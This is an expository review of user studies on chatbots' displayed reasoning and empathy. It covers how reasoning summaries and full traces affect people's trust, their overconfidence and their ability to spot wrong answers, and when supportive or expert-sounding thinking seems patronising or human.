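Most commercial chatbots now show summaries of their reasoning, so it matters whether a summary affects people differently from a full trace. An experiment by Fernandes and colleagues compared summaries and full traces with answers alone. Participants solved ten logic problems with help from a chatbot. For one problem, they had to choose which of five statements was most like Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. They had to message the chatbot at least once about each problem and could ask as many further questions as they liked.

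People who saw a full trace then had to click a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI models got five out of ten right, so someone who copied every answer would score about five.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
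| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The fairest comparison is between answers alone and answers with summaries, because OpenAI's GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, a standardised effect of about 0.3, and enjoyment by 0.58 points, an effect of about 0.45, but did not improve people's scores. The model was no more accurate with a summary, so the extra trust was unwarranted, but it did no measurable harm. If it had led people to copy many more wrong answers, their scores should have dropped towards five.

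People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than those who saw only answers. The length of the traces may not be the reason, because this group also used a different model and was the only one that had to click to see the answer. GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, instead. Both models solved five of the ten problems, but one may have made more convincing mistakes or given less clear explanations. The paper's discussion describes these participants as performing at the level of the model alone, although their average of 5.46 was significantly above the model's score.

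#### People did not know how well they had done

All three groups overestimated their scores by roughly two problems. The error was largest in the full-trace group because its members got fewer problems right than people who saw only the answers, but estimated almost exactly the same score (7.91 correct).

In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores (correlations between 0.07 and 0.10). Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that summaries would help people judge their own performance, but the results did not support this.

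People who enjoyed the chatbot more also overestimated themselves more. After the researchers accounted for enjoyment, trust no longer significantly predicted overestimation. The researchers suggest that easy-to-read text gives people a feeling of understanding, which people mistake for having solved the problem. This is plausible but hard to establish from these data, because participants rated trust and enjoyment at the end, and those who trusted the chatbot more also tended to enjoy it more.

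#### Why a summary can seem more complete

About one in ten people in the full-trace group complained that the traces were hard work. One asked the chatbot to "dumb it down", and another called the responses "so incredibly long".

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports a study in which 100 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well people understood them, and summaries of those traces scored 4.55. People also agreed more strongly that the summaries had no major gaps or missing steps (4.54 versus 3.33).

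That second result is odd, since a summary leaves things out by design. Readers may think a tidy summary is complete because they can't see what is missing, and may mistake the false starts in a raw trace for gaps. If so, summaries could hide the signs of difficulty that would make a careful reader doubt the answer.

### Which layout helps people find mistakes?

People do not always prefer the layout that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting an AI's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning for the maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles, and the researchers added a single error to some of it. Participants looked for errors, rated how much they would rely on each layout when making a decision, and chose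 a favourite.

| Layout | Favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan followed by its steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
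| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

More people chose the plan than any other layout, but they found only 57% of the errors in it, compared with almost all of the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. A plan may make reasoning look well organised while giving the reader more text to search and more places to miss an error.

Lim and colleagues also emphasise false alarms, in which people reported an error in correct reasoning. These were most common for the series of smaller questions, which participants most often named as the best layout for pinpointing errors. The percentages make this evidence look much stronger than it is, because each person judged each layout only once in this part of the study and only about half of the examples were correct. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two false alarms out of 26 and five out of 24, so the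 difference could easily be due to chance.

People said they would rely most on the plain layout, where they were also best at finding mistakes, as a designer would hope. But they rated only how much they intended to rely on each layout, and the layouts differed in length and wording as well as structure.

Schröppel (2026) found a similar gap between impressions and results in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The paper tested a new design that divided reasoning into self-contained steps and let people click to see which earlier steps each one depended on. Eighty people checked four maths answers, two of which were wrong, using either this design or ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

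People rated the new design as more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). But they judged 62% of the answers correctly with it and 68% with ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not significant. The new design was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning, and Schröppel suggests this length may have cancelled out the benefits of its structure.

Trust was high with both designs, at 6.13 and 6.03 out of 7, although half the initial answers were wrong. Neither design seems to have given people a realistic idea of how often the AI made mistakes.

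### Using the reasoning to check the answer

The best argument for showing reasoning is that people can read it to check whether the answer deserves their trust. Many participants in Sun and colleagues' fact-checking study said they did this. One checked whether the chatbot had considered "certain things that I was thinking about". Another would not trust an answer after finding a mistake in one of the steps.

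Contradictions between the reasoning and the answer especially hurt trust. One person became "more wary" when the answer seemed right but the reasoning pointed to a different one. Participants valued separate steps, signs of uncertainty and moments when the AI corrected itself. Some wanted a summary they could expand into the full reasoning.

Other people work out their own answer and compare it with the chatbot's. In the logic experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described doing this. "If I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer," one wrote. But 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group mainly took their answers from the chatbot. The researchers classified participants using their written accounts of how they used the chatbot, which may not match what they did.

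#### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Checking an AI's answer is hardest when someone could not solve the problem alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had answered half of them correctly, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

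Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw the answer alone, and the others saw a full trace, a summary, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote these arguments afterwards.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
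| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted about 15 more right answers per 100 than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same number of wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. These figures do not support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

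The improvement with traces is uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the 15-point increase has a margin of error of at least 13 points either way. People who saw the arguments for and against accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is a more clearly useful pattern, but these differences are even smaller.

Traces seemed most useful to participants who said they could not solve a problem. In this group, those with a trace judged 59% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. Among participants who said they knew the solution immediately, the figures were 64% with a trace and 80% without one. This second group made few judgements, so the apparent harm may be due to chance.

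People's ratings of a trace's helpfulness were a poor guide to whether it had helped them judge the answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). Wrong answers may have come with more confusing traces, so confusion could have been a useful warning.

#### What makes checking easier

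Several studies suggest that displayed reasoning is safer when people can compare it with something else. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot also provided sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A summary that leaves out inconsistencies could therefore remove a clue that the answer is wrong.

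*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which participants could open two passages of evidence. Showing explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with showing none. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to recognize when persuasive explanations were misleading.

Seeing the reasoning can also help people understand what a system has done with their data. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) tested this with 84 people and an AI assistant for data analysis. Showing the chain of thought significantly improved "representational fidelity" (roughly, how accurately people understand what the data represent). The results also suggested that it indirectly helped them do the task better.

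How much an explanation helps depends on the task. Of the aids tested in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model worked best for verbal logic problems. Showing the AI's estimated probabilities worked best for visual puzzles, though that comparison was only descriptive. The difference may arise because a verbal explanation is harder to check against a visual pattern than against a written problem.

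Feedback also affects how much people listen to an AI, even when it doesn't display its reasoning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who learned the correct answers adjusted how much they listened to an AI. People who didn't get that feedback were persuaded as easily by an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right four times. Participants in the hiring experiment also got no feedback, which may have made it harder to learn when to override the AI.

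People can make few of these checks on advice about personal problems. Someone asking how to apologize to a sister has no passage of evidence about what she is feeling, and if the apology fails, they cannot find out whether different advice would have worked. They may also defer to the chatbot because they feel that it understands them. A chatbot could make checking easier by stating what it has assumed about the sister, since the user can correct those assumptions much more easily than they can judge the advice as a whole.

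## When does displayed thinking seem patronising or fake?

In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, supportive thinking made a chatbot seem warmer on average, but some participants found it patronising or fake. Others found the support unnecessary, the advice disappointing after the thinking, or the expert tone cold. Related experiments that varied chatbots' replies suggest that a chatbot that claims to feel emotions can seem both warmer and less authentic, and that people judge generic replies more harshly when the chatbot is supposed to be an expert.

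### Four complaints

Some people disliked the idea of a chatbot expressing care. They called the supportive thinking "patronizing", "weird" or "inauthentic". One wrote, "It tried to express sympathy and connect with me, but it felt fake." This person was describing the chatbot's response, but the sympathy was probably in the thinking panel, because the advice prompt asked only for a short solution. People may not separate the response from the thinking when they decide whether a chatbot is sincere.

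Other people thought the support did not fit the problem. Each participant discussed both a habit and a difficult feeling, and a promise of empathy can seem excessive before advice about a habit like late-night snacking. One participant wrote that their habit "didn't necessitate deep emotional support". This reaction was probably not typical, since supportive thinking raised warmth ratings as much for habits as for feelings.

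People in both thinking groups complained that the reply fell short of the thinking. One participant who saw supportive thinking had expected "a lot more empathetic and personalised answer". Another, who saw expertise-focused thinking, thought the chatbot was preparing a strategic, personal response, but found the advice so basic that the thinking added to their disappointment: "the effort displayed did not match the outcome."

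Several people also found expertise-focused thinking "cold" or "uncaring", especially when the problem they had described involved feelings. One participant "felt like it was silly and the chatbot didn't care". Another received useful corrections to a loan application, but complained that the chatbot "never answered anything concerning how I was feeling".

The expert wording may not have caused this coldness. For problems with feelings, the expertise group rated the chatbot slightly higher than the group that saw no thinking did, both on emotional responsiveness (43.7 versus 39.6 out of 100) and on warmth (4.33 versus 4.12 out of 7). If claims of expertise made a chatbot seem colder, these ratings should have been lower. The brusque advice, which every group received, is a more likely cause.

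#### Who complained

According to Cox and colleagues, the people who found supportive thinking patronising or inauthentic tended to see chatbots as tools. One participant wanted "simple direct responses, not a pop psych opinion". Seeing chatbots as tools could plausibly explain this reaction, but the link rests on the researchers' reading of the comments. They asked participants how far they believed that chatbots have feelings and intelligence, but they report using the answers only to check that the three groups were similar. They do not report whether sceptics disliked supportive thinking more. Some people may also have called the chatbot a tool because it had annoyed them.

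People who used a chatbot designed to help them think differently about stress were similarly split. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another thought the chatbot was "trying too hard". A third knew it was a bot but said "it still felt like it was trying to be understanding". Some of the critics disliked talking to any chatbot about their well-being, so perhaps no wording would have satisfied them.

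People do not always reject a chatbot's empathy when they believe it is simulated. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described such empathy as "programmed". One said that a chatbot "can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy for someone else". Another said that people could know this and still find the simulation comforting. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could recognise someone's emotions, but not that it could share them or care about the person. Displayed reasoning that accurately describes the user's situation might therefore seem less fake than reasoning in which the chatbot claims to care about it.

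#### How many complained

The comments cannot show how common these reactions are among chatbot users, because Cox and colleagues do not count the complaints and only 77 people saw supportive thinking.

If supportive thinking pleased many people but repelled others, ratings from people who saw it should be more spread out than ratings from people who saw no thinking. For problems with feelings, the standard deviation of emotional responsiveness ratings was 30.4 points with supportive thinking and 26.9 without. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

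### When the reply falls short

Cox and colleagues explain the disappointment with expectancy violation theory, which Judee Burgoon developed in the 1970s to explain how people react when others behave unexpectedly. The article *Expectancy violations theory* on doc.surf describes its three main components:

- **Expectancies** are what someone anticipates from another person. They can concern what usually happens or what ought to happen.
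- **Violation valence** is how good or bad an unexpected act seems.
- **Communicator reward valence** is how rewarding the other person seems to deal with. People may forgive an odd remark from a friend more easily than the same remark from a stranger.

The theory fits the participant who expected a strategic response. The displayed thinking raised their expectations, and the basic advice fell short of them. The participant also had no history with the chatbot that might have made them more forgiving. Without the thinking panel, the same advice might have seemed adequate.

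Displayed thinking did not lower any of the chatbot's average ratings, so most people probably did not react this way. The thinking apparently leads some people to read the advice more favourably, like the participant who called the thinking a "preface", and leads others to expect more than the advice delivers. Cox and colleagues did not ask people what they expected before the advice appeared, so the only evidence of disappointment comes from comments.

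#### An expert with generic replies

Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of disappointment directly in *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*. They labelled a social support chatbot as an expert or a non-expert, and had it give either generic replies or contingent ones, which responded to what the person had written. The participants were college students under academic stress during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Human-Chatbot Connection with Professor Rheu*.

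When the chatbot's replies responded to what people had said, people thought better of it and felt that it had validated their emotions, whether it was labelled an "expert" or a "non-expert". When the replies were generic, people judged the "expert" more harshly than the "non-expert" and felt less validated by it. Claiming expertise can therefore make people think less of a chatbot when its replies do not support the claim.

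In the university's article, Rheu says that generic replies were detrimental "only when the chatbot 'boasted' about its ability to help". This claim is stronger than the one in the published summary of the experiment, where contingent replies had benefits under both labels. A generic reply may disappoint people less when the chatbot makes modest claims, but a relevant reply is still better.

Expertise-focused thinking did not lower the average ratings in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, although it resembles the expert label. This is probably because their chatbot's advice was basic but not wholly generic. For example, it suggested calling or visiting to someone who felt guilty about neglecting their parents. Such a reply falls between the two kinds that Rheu and colleagues tested, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was good enough.

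#### Is expectation the right explanation?

Lew and Walther (2023) found less support for expectancy violation theory in an experiment on online shopping chats. They varied whether the other party was a human or a chatbot, how quickly it replied and how closely its replies followed what the customer had written. Both humans and chatbots seemed more credible when they replied faster and followed the customer's messages more closely. Lew and Walther concluded that communication scripts, people's learned ideas of how a type of conversation should go, explained the results better than violated expectations did.

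On this view, a generic reply disappoints mainly because any helper should respond to the problem, whatever people expected beforehand. That could explain why contingent replies helped under both labels in Rheu and colleagues' experiment, but not why generic replies did worse under the expert label. Expectations therefore probably matter too, at least when a chatbot is offering support.

### Do caring replies seem authentic?

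PETS does not measure authenticity, but Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, measured it separately from warmth in three experiments.

In the first, 355 people imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed or moved. They described the symptoms to a chatbot on an imitation health website. The chatbot followed a script and suggested that muscular tension was the likeliest cause, ahead of a spinal problem or a heart attack. Three or four times during the conversation, it added a remark of one kind:

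- **Feeling with the user:** "I can well understand your concerns."
- **Feeling sorry for the user:** "I feel sorry for you."
- **Offering help:** "I will give my best to help you."

A fourth version had no such remarks. In a pre-test with 177 other people, the offers of help seemed at least as empathetic overall as the expressions of feeling.

In the second experiment, with 345 people, the chatbot had the name Jan and a photograph of a male doctor. In the third, 361 people watched a recorded text conversation between a patient and a human physician who made the same kinds of remarks. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

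| Remarks | Chatbot: warmth | Chatbot: authenticity | "Jan": warmth | "Jan": authenticity | Physician: warmth | Physician: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Feeling with the user | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Feeling sorry for the user | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Offering help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |

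Every kind of remark made the chatbots and the physician seem significantly warmer. But expressions of feeling made both chatbots seem significantly less authentic, and this loss was larger than the gain in warmth. Offers of help also made the unnamed chatbot seem less authentic, but only by about half a point, and didn't significantly change how authentic Jan seemed. None of the remarks significantly changed how authentic the physician seemed.

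These results support the complaint that care from a machine can feel fake. They also show that a chatbot can seem warmer but less authentic. Even the lowest authenticity rating, 4.19, was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so although the chatbots' sympathy seemed less authentic, it didn't seem fake to most people.

The authenticity questionnaire, which Seitz developed for these experiments, may also exaggerate the loss. One of its five statements was that the chatbot "tried to pretend to be something it is not". Someone could agree with this because a chatbot cannot feel sorry, without finding the conversation insincere or unpleasant. Another statement, that the chatbot was "play-acting just to please patients", is closer to the complaint that supportive thinking felt fake.

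#### What happened to trust

People who found the chatbot warmer trusted it more, and so did people who found it more authentic. In the first experiment, each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each extra point of authenticity with 0.28 more. For a chatbot that claimed to feel with the user, the two changes roughly cancel out:

- Gain through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 = 0.24
- Loss through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 = −0.29

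The remarks had no significant overall effect on trust in either chatbot experiment, so the loss of authenticity seems to have offset all of the gain.

The experiment with the physician makes this explanation less certain. The physician's remarks raised warmth without reducing authenticity, so trust should have increased if the explanation is right. The same calculation predicts a gain of about 0.3 points for remarks about feeling with the patient, but trust hardly differed between the groups. Something else may have kept trust from rising, such as people's focus on whether the diagnosis was right. Seitz also did not randomise warmth or authenticity, and people rated both in the same questionnaire as trust, so the calculation cannot prove that either one affected trust.

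#### Was it because the speaker was a machine?

The physician experiment suggests that people accept sympathy more readily from a human than from a chatbot. But Seitz recruited people separately for each experiment, so they were not randomly assigned to the physician or the chatbot. Participants in the physician experiment also watched a conversation instead of taking part in one, and the physician paused before replying.

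Seitz excluded people who thought the physician was a chatbot. This made sense for a test of human empathy, but some of those people may have made the mistake because the physician's sympathy sounded scripted. If so, excluding them would leave a group more likely to find the physician authentic.

Experiments that change only what people believe about the speaker provide better evidence. Nautilus' *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you* describes one in which 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. The researchers told half of them that a human would answer and the other half that ChatGPT would, but AI wrote all the replies. People reported more positive and fewer negative emotions when they thought a human had answered.

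TechTarget reports a similar result from a study in *MIS Quarterly*, in which participants saw identical messages from a therapist. Those who believed the therapist was a chatbot overwhelmingly found the messages judgmental. Neither report includes authenticity ratings, but both suggest that some people would dislike a chatbot's supportive words however well chosen they were.

### When politeness becomes condescending

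A chatbot can be patronising without claiming any feelings. In *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots* (Bowman, Cooney and colleagues, 2024), 39 young adults tried three chatbots for recording their mood. One was direct: "Rate your mood on a scale of 1-5." Another apologised for intruding, with phrases such as "Sorry to bother you". The third was more personal, with "Great to see you!" and "I'm curious to know how you slept last night."

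Many participants found the apologetic chatbot condescending, passive-aggressive or sarcastic. They particularly disliked the opening apology, and several pointed out that users would probably have chosen to download such a chatbot. Some also criticised the closing remark, "That wasn't too hard was it", because it implied that the task had been easy. One participant said that a user might have just written about a terrible day or a fight with their mother.

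Supportive thinking can contain similar assumptions. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, one statement ended with the aim of assuring the user "that seeking help is a positive step". The user had asked how to stay calm with too many tasks and had expressed no doubts about seeking help. Some people would find this reassuring, but others might find it patronising to be praised just for sending a message.

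People rated the personal chatbot highest. On a scale from 1 to 7, it scored 4.33 for caring about them and 4.21 for trust, compared with 3.15 and 3.33 for the direct chatbot. One person said "it kind of felt like it was happy to see me", although they knew it was a bot. But its show of interest made a few people suspicious. When it said an answer would be helpful for it to know, one participant wondered what it was doing with their data and said, "I want it to be helpful for me."

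Higher average trust can therefore hide distrust among a minority. Similarly, the apologetic chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from the direct chatbot's, despite the strong criticism in interviews. But the study was small, and participants acted out mildly pleasant situations, such as meeting friends after work. People in real distress might react more strongly, in either direction.

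Less polished wording has drawbacks too. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) had 158 people imagine making choices such as buying an unhealthy meal. A chatbot then recommended something better directly, politely, or with slips of the tongue designed to seem spontaneous and authentic, such as "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

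Politeness was generally the most persuasive style and provoked the least anger, but people found it boring. The slips seemed more surprising, funny and human, but they also provoked reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. A raw reasoning trace could have a similar effect if it contained a blunt judgement that the reply then put tactfully. The user might find the trace more candid than a polished summary, but also more irritating.

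### From replies to displayed thinking

These experiments on authenticity and politeness all varied the chatbot's replies, not its displayed thinking. As of December 2026, no experiment seems to have had people rate the authenticity of a chatbot's displayed thinking about a personal problem.

The closest measure comes from research on reasoning tasks. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* found that people rated raw traces from DeepSeek R1 as less faithful than summaries or explanations written afterwards, and as the most frustrating and mentally demanding to read. Participants were judging the quality of reasoning, so the result does not show whether a raw trace about a quarrel would seem insincere. But it suggests that unedited text does not automatically seem more genuine.

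Seitz's distinction between feelings and offers of help may help predict how people would react to different displays. "That makes me sad", an example thought from the mental health chatbot ELLMO, is close to "I feel sorry for you", so it might make the chatbot seem warmer but somewhat less authentic. The supportive statements in the experiment by Cox and colleagues are harder to classify because they described what the chatbot aimed to do, like an offer of help, but also promised empathy. They might therefore reduce authenticity less than a claim of sadness would.

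People might also react differently to a statement in displayed thinking than to the same statement in a reply. They may find the thinking more sincere because they treat it as the chatbot's private thoughts, or more manipulative because a statement such as "I aim to be empathetic" reveals that the empathy is a strategy. Seitz's chatbots also repeated stock remarks in every conversation, whereas the supportive thinking mentioned each participant's own problem. Seitz suggests that empathy might seem more authentic when a chatbot expresses it only after correctly recognising how the user feels.

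### Possible remedies

#### Matching the display to the problem

Cox and colleagues suggest that displayed thinking should adapt to the conversation. A chatbot could show supportive thinking after a message about grief and leave it out after a question about snacking.

Branch and Covaci (2026), in *Who Cares?*, make a related argument about replies. They had GPT-5.2 answer the same messages in an empathetic and a neutral style. In one message, a user asked why their application had been rejected. Branch and Covaci argue that a public service's chatbot that replies "I'm sorry you're dealing with that" appears to side with the user while representing the institution that made the decision. They consider an empathetic style suitable only if the system can fulfil the role its wording implies. They did not test this with users.

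The topic alone is a poor guide to how much support someone wants. A person who cannot stop smoking may feel deeply ashamed, while someone with a painful problem may want only facts, as did one participant who said they already had enough emotional trauma. It might be better to match the displayed thinking to what the person asks for. The chatbot would still have to interpret the request correctly, and some of Bowman and colleagues' participants worried that they could feel misunderstood if a chatbot made assumptions about their feelings.

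#### Letting users choose

Cox and colleagues also cite research that supports letting users customise a chatbot's conversational style. This would suit both the people who felt supported and those who wanted simple answers, and designers would not have to guess which group someone belongs to.

A single setting may not be enough, because the same person can want different things at different times. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants generally preferred a polite chatbot but would choose the direct one when in a hurry or a good mood. They thought the personal chatbot was better for low moods, when they might want to reflect for longer.

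Some products already give users a simple choice by hiding the thinking until they click to see it. This spares people who would find it irritating, but others may never discover text they would have found comforting. None of these studies tested whether giving people a choice makes the thinking seem more authentic.

#### Promising only what the reply delivers

This remedy has the most direct experimental support, because Rheu and colleagues found that generic replies did more harm after a claim of expertise. A developer can make the claim more modest or improve the replies. The results favour improving the replies, since contingent replies helped under either label, while more modest claims only made generic replies less disappointing.

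Developers could also check whether the thinking matches the reply. *Design Theater* (2026) examines whether the design reasons displayed by tools that generate user interfaces are consistent with what they give the user. The equivalent check for a support chatbot would be whether the reply contains the empathy, evidence or personal strategy that the thinking mentions.

The chatbot promised psychological insights in its displayed thinking to the participant who felt guilty about their parents, then advised regular calls or visits. A more accurate display, invented here as an example, would be "I'll suggest one simple way to keep in touch with your parents." This line claims no expertise or feeling, and it matches the advice.

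The line also most resembles the offers of help in Seitz's experiments, which raised perceived warmth about as much as expressions of feeling did but reduced perceived authenticity less. But it might not make a chatbot seem as warm as the supportive thinking did, because some people valued the explicit promise of empathy. For them, it might be better to keep the promise and write a kinder reply.

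## Does displayed thinking make people see a mind in the chatbot?

Some displayed thinking leads people to describe a chatbot in human terms, but no study has shown that it changes what they believe about chatbots in general. Experiments on other cues, such as warmth and expressed emotion, suggest that most of what makes a chatbot seem human does not make people follow its advice. This distinction matters for a recent argument that chatbots should not show users their reasons at all.

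### A friend or a textbook

In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, several people who saw emotionally supportive thinking called the chatbot "a friend", "real" or "human". One said the pause to think "made the conversation feel more real and human". People who saw expertise-focused thinking more often used words such as "search engine", "textbook" and "robotic". Some meant this as a criticism, but others liked having a source that seemed neutral and objective.

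People who weren't shown the chatbot's thinking also called it "robotic" or a "machine", and often said they would rather use a search engine.

The supportive content probably mattered more than the format in making the chatbot seem human. Both kinds of thinking used "I" and appeared in the same panel for five seconds, so if the format were enough, the expertise group should have made human comparisons too. However, Cox and colleagues do not report how many people used each word.

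Psychologists often distinguish agency, the capacity to reason and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel, and a chatbot can seem to have one without the other. One person in the expertise group wrote that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem", crediting it with something like agency. People can believe a chatbot's answers without thinking it has feelings.

### Why beliefs about chatbots did not differ

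The three groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they believed that chatbots have feelings and intelligence. Cox and colleagues asked only to check that the groups were comparable, but they asked after both conversations, so the answers also provide a rough test of whether the displays changed anyone's beliefs.

These answers do not contradict the comments. The questions were about chatbots in general, while the comments were about the one chatbot people had just used. People can form an impression of one chatbot without changing their opinion of chatbots in general.

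People may also describe a chatbot in human terms without meaning them literally. *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on human responses to AI, cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged did not have them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* says some of this talk is harmless fun or role play, but warns that a significant number of users may mean it. A comment that the chatbot was like "a friend" could be meant either way.

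The displays may also have changed beliefs too slightly for the study to detect. With about 77 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, and could easily miss a smaller one. Participants also saw only two short displays, whereas a regular user might see hundreds.

### The argument that visible reasoning encourages deference

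In November 2026, Lack and colleagues argued that visible reasoning can lead people to hand over judgements that they should make themselves. Theirs is a conceptual paper. They ran no experiment, and they acknowledge that the evidence from everyday use is largely anecdotal. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Reasoning text resembles human thought.** It reads like someone working through a problem, as in "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption". Labels such as "thinking" strengthen the resemblance.
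2. **Users therefore treat the system as a thinker.** This makes it seem like something that could take over a judgement.
3. **Users also believe that the system knows more than they do.** This makes it seem worth deferring to.
4. **The text does not justify that authority.** It may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so people may replace their own judgement with a plausible story.

Lack and colleagues call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference. They point out that all humans can think, but most people would want to know that someone was competent before letting them calculate a drug dose or interpret a contract. On this account, seeming human only makes it conceivable to defer to a chatbot, and people actually defer because they believe it knows more than they do.

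That belief, they argue, combines the long-held view that machines are precise and objective with the newer impression that chatbots understand language as a person does. In one medical study they cite, some clinicians saw AI explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". These clinicians let the AI's view replace their own evidence instead of weighing one against the other.

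Lack and colleagues also warn that people may assume a system that does one task well can do related tasks. In humans, skill at one task often reflects a broader ability, so people make this assumption more easily if the system seems to think like a human. Their example is someone who relies on a companion chatbot during a mental health crisis.

### Does reasoning text suggest a mind?

There is some evidence for the first half of this argument, but it comes from chatbots' replies rather than their displayed reasoning. For *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Kang, Yun and colleagues asked 123 people in South Korea to read 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and rate how conscious each one made the AI seem. Three researchers separately scored the passages for eight features, including emotion, knowledge and logical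 reasoning. When the team analysed each participant's ratings individually, these features significantly predicted the ratings for 82 people.

The features that most often made the AI seem conscious were self-reflection (for 39 people) and expressing its own emotions (for 35). An emphasis on knowledge was the main feature that made it seem less conscious, with a significant effect for 39 people. Similarly, participants in the experiment on displayed thinking used the word "human" about supportive statements and "textbook" about claims of expertise.

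These results apply less well to a typical reasoning trace. Kang and colleagues used "self-reflection" to mean recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on one's internal states. A phrase such as "I revise that assumption" shows a little self-reflection, but most of a trace is closer to logical reasoning, which was not among the main influences. A trace about a maths problem might therefore do little to make a chatbot seem conscious. It could still make the chatbot seem intelligent, but participants did not rate intelligence. The passages also differed in many ways, so the study cannot show that adding self-reflection to a text would change how people see the AI.

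Replacing "I" with "the system" in a chatbot's thinking panel might have little effect on how people see it. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two terms before reasoning displays became common. In the experiment, 2,165 people in the United States used a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". Some only read its responses, while others also heard them spoken. Adding speech made the system seem more human and its information more accurate. Using "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but in only one context.

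#### When a machine confides too much

A chatbot that expresses more feeling does not always seem more human. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 South Korean students complete a scripted session with an AI counsellor. Depending on the group, the counsellor presented facts, described a painful experience someone else had told it about, or claimed the experience as its own and confided its feelings. Its picture showed either a woman or a faceless device.

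Students who saw the picture of the device felt closest to the counsellor when it described someone else's experience, and less close when it claimed the pain as its own. The analysis suggests that this claim made the counsellor seem less human, which reduced closeness and trust. When students saw the woman's photograph instead, ratings generally rose as the counsellor confided more.

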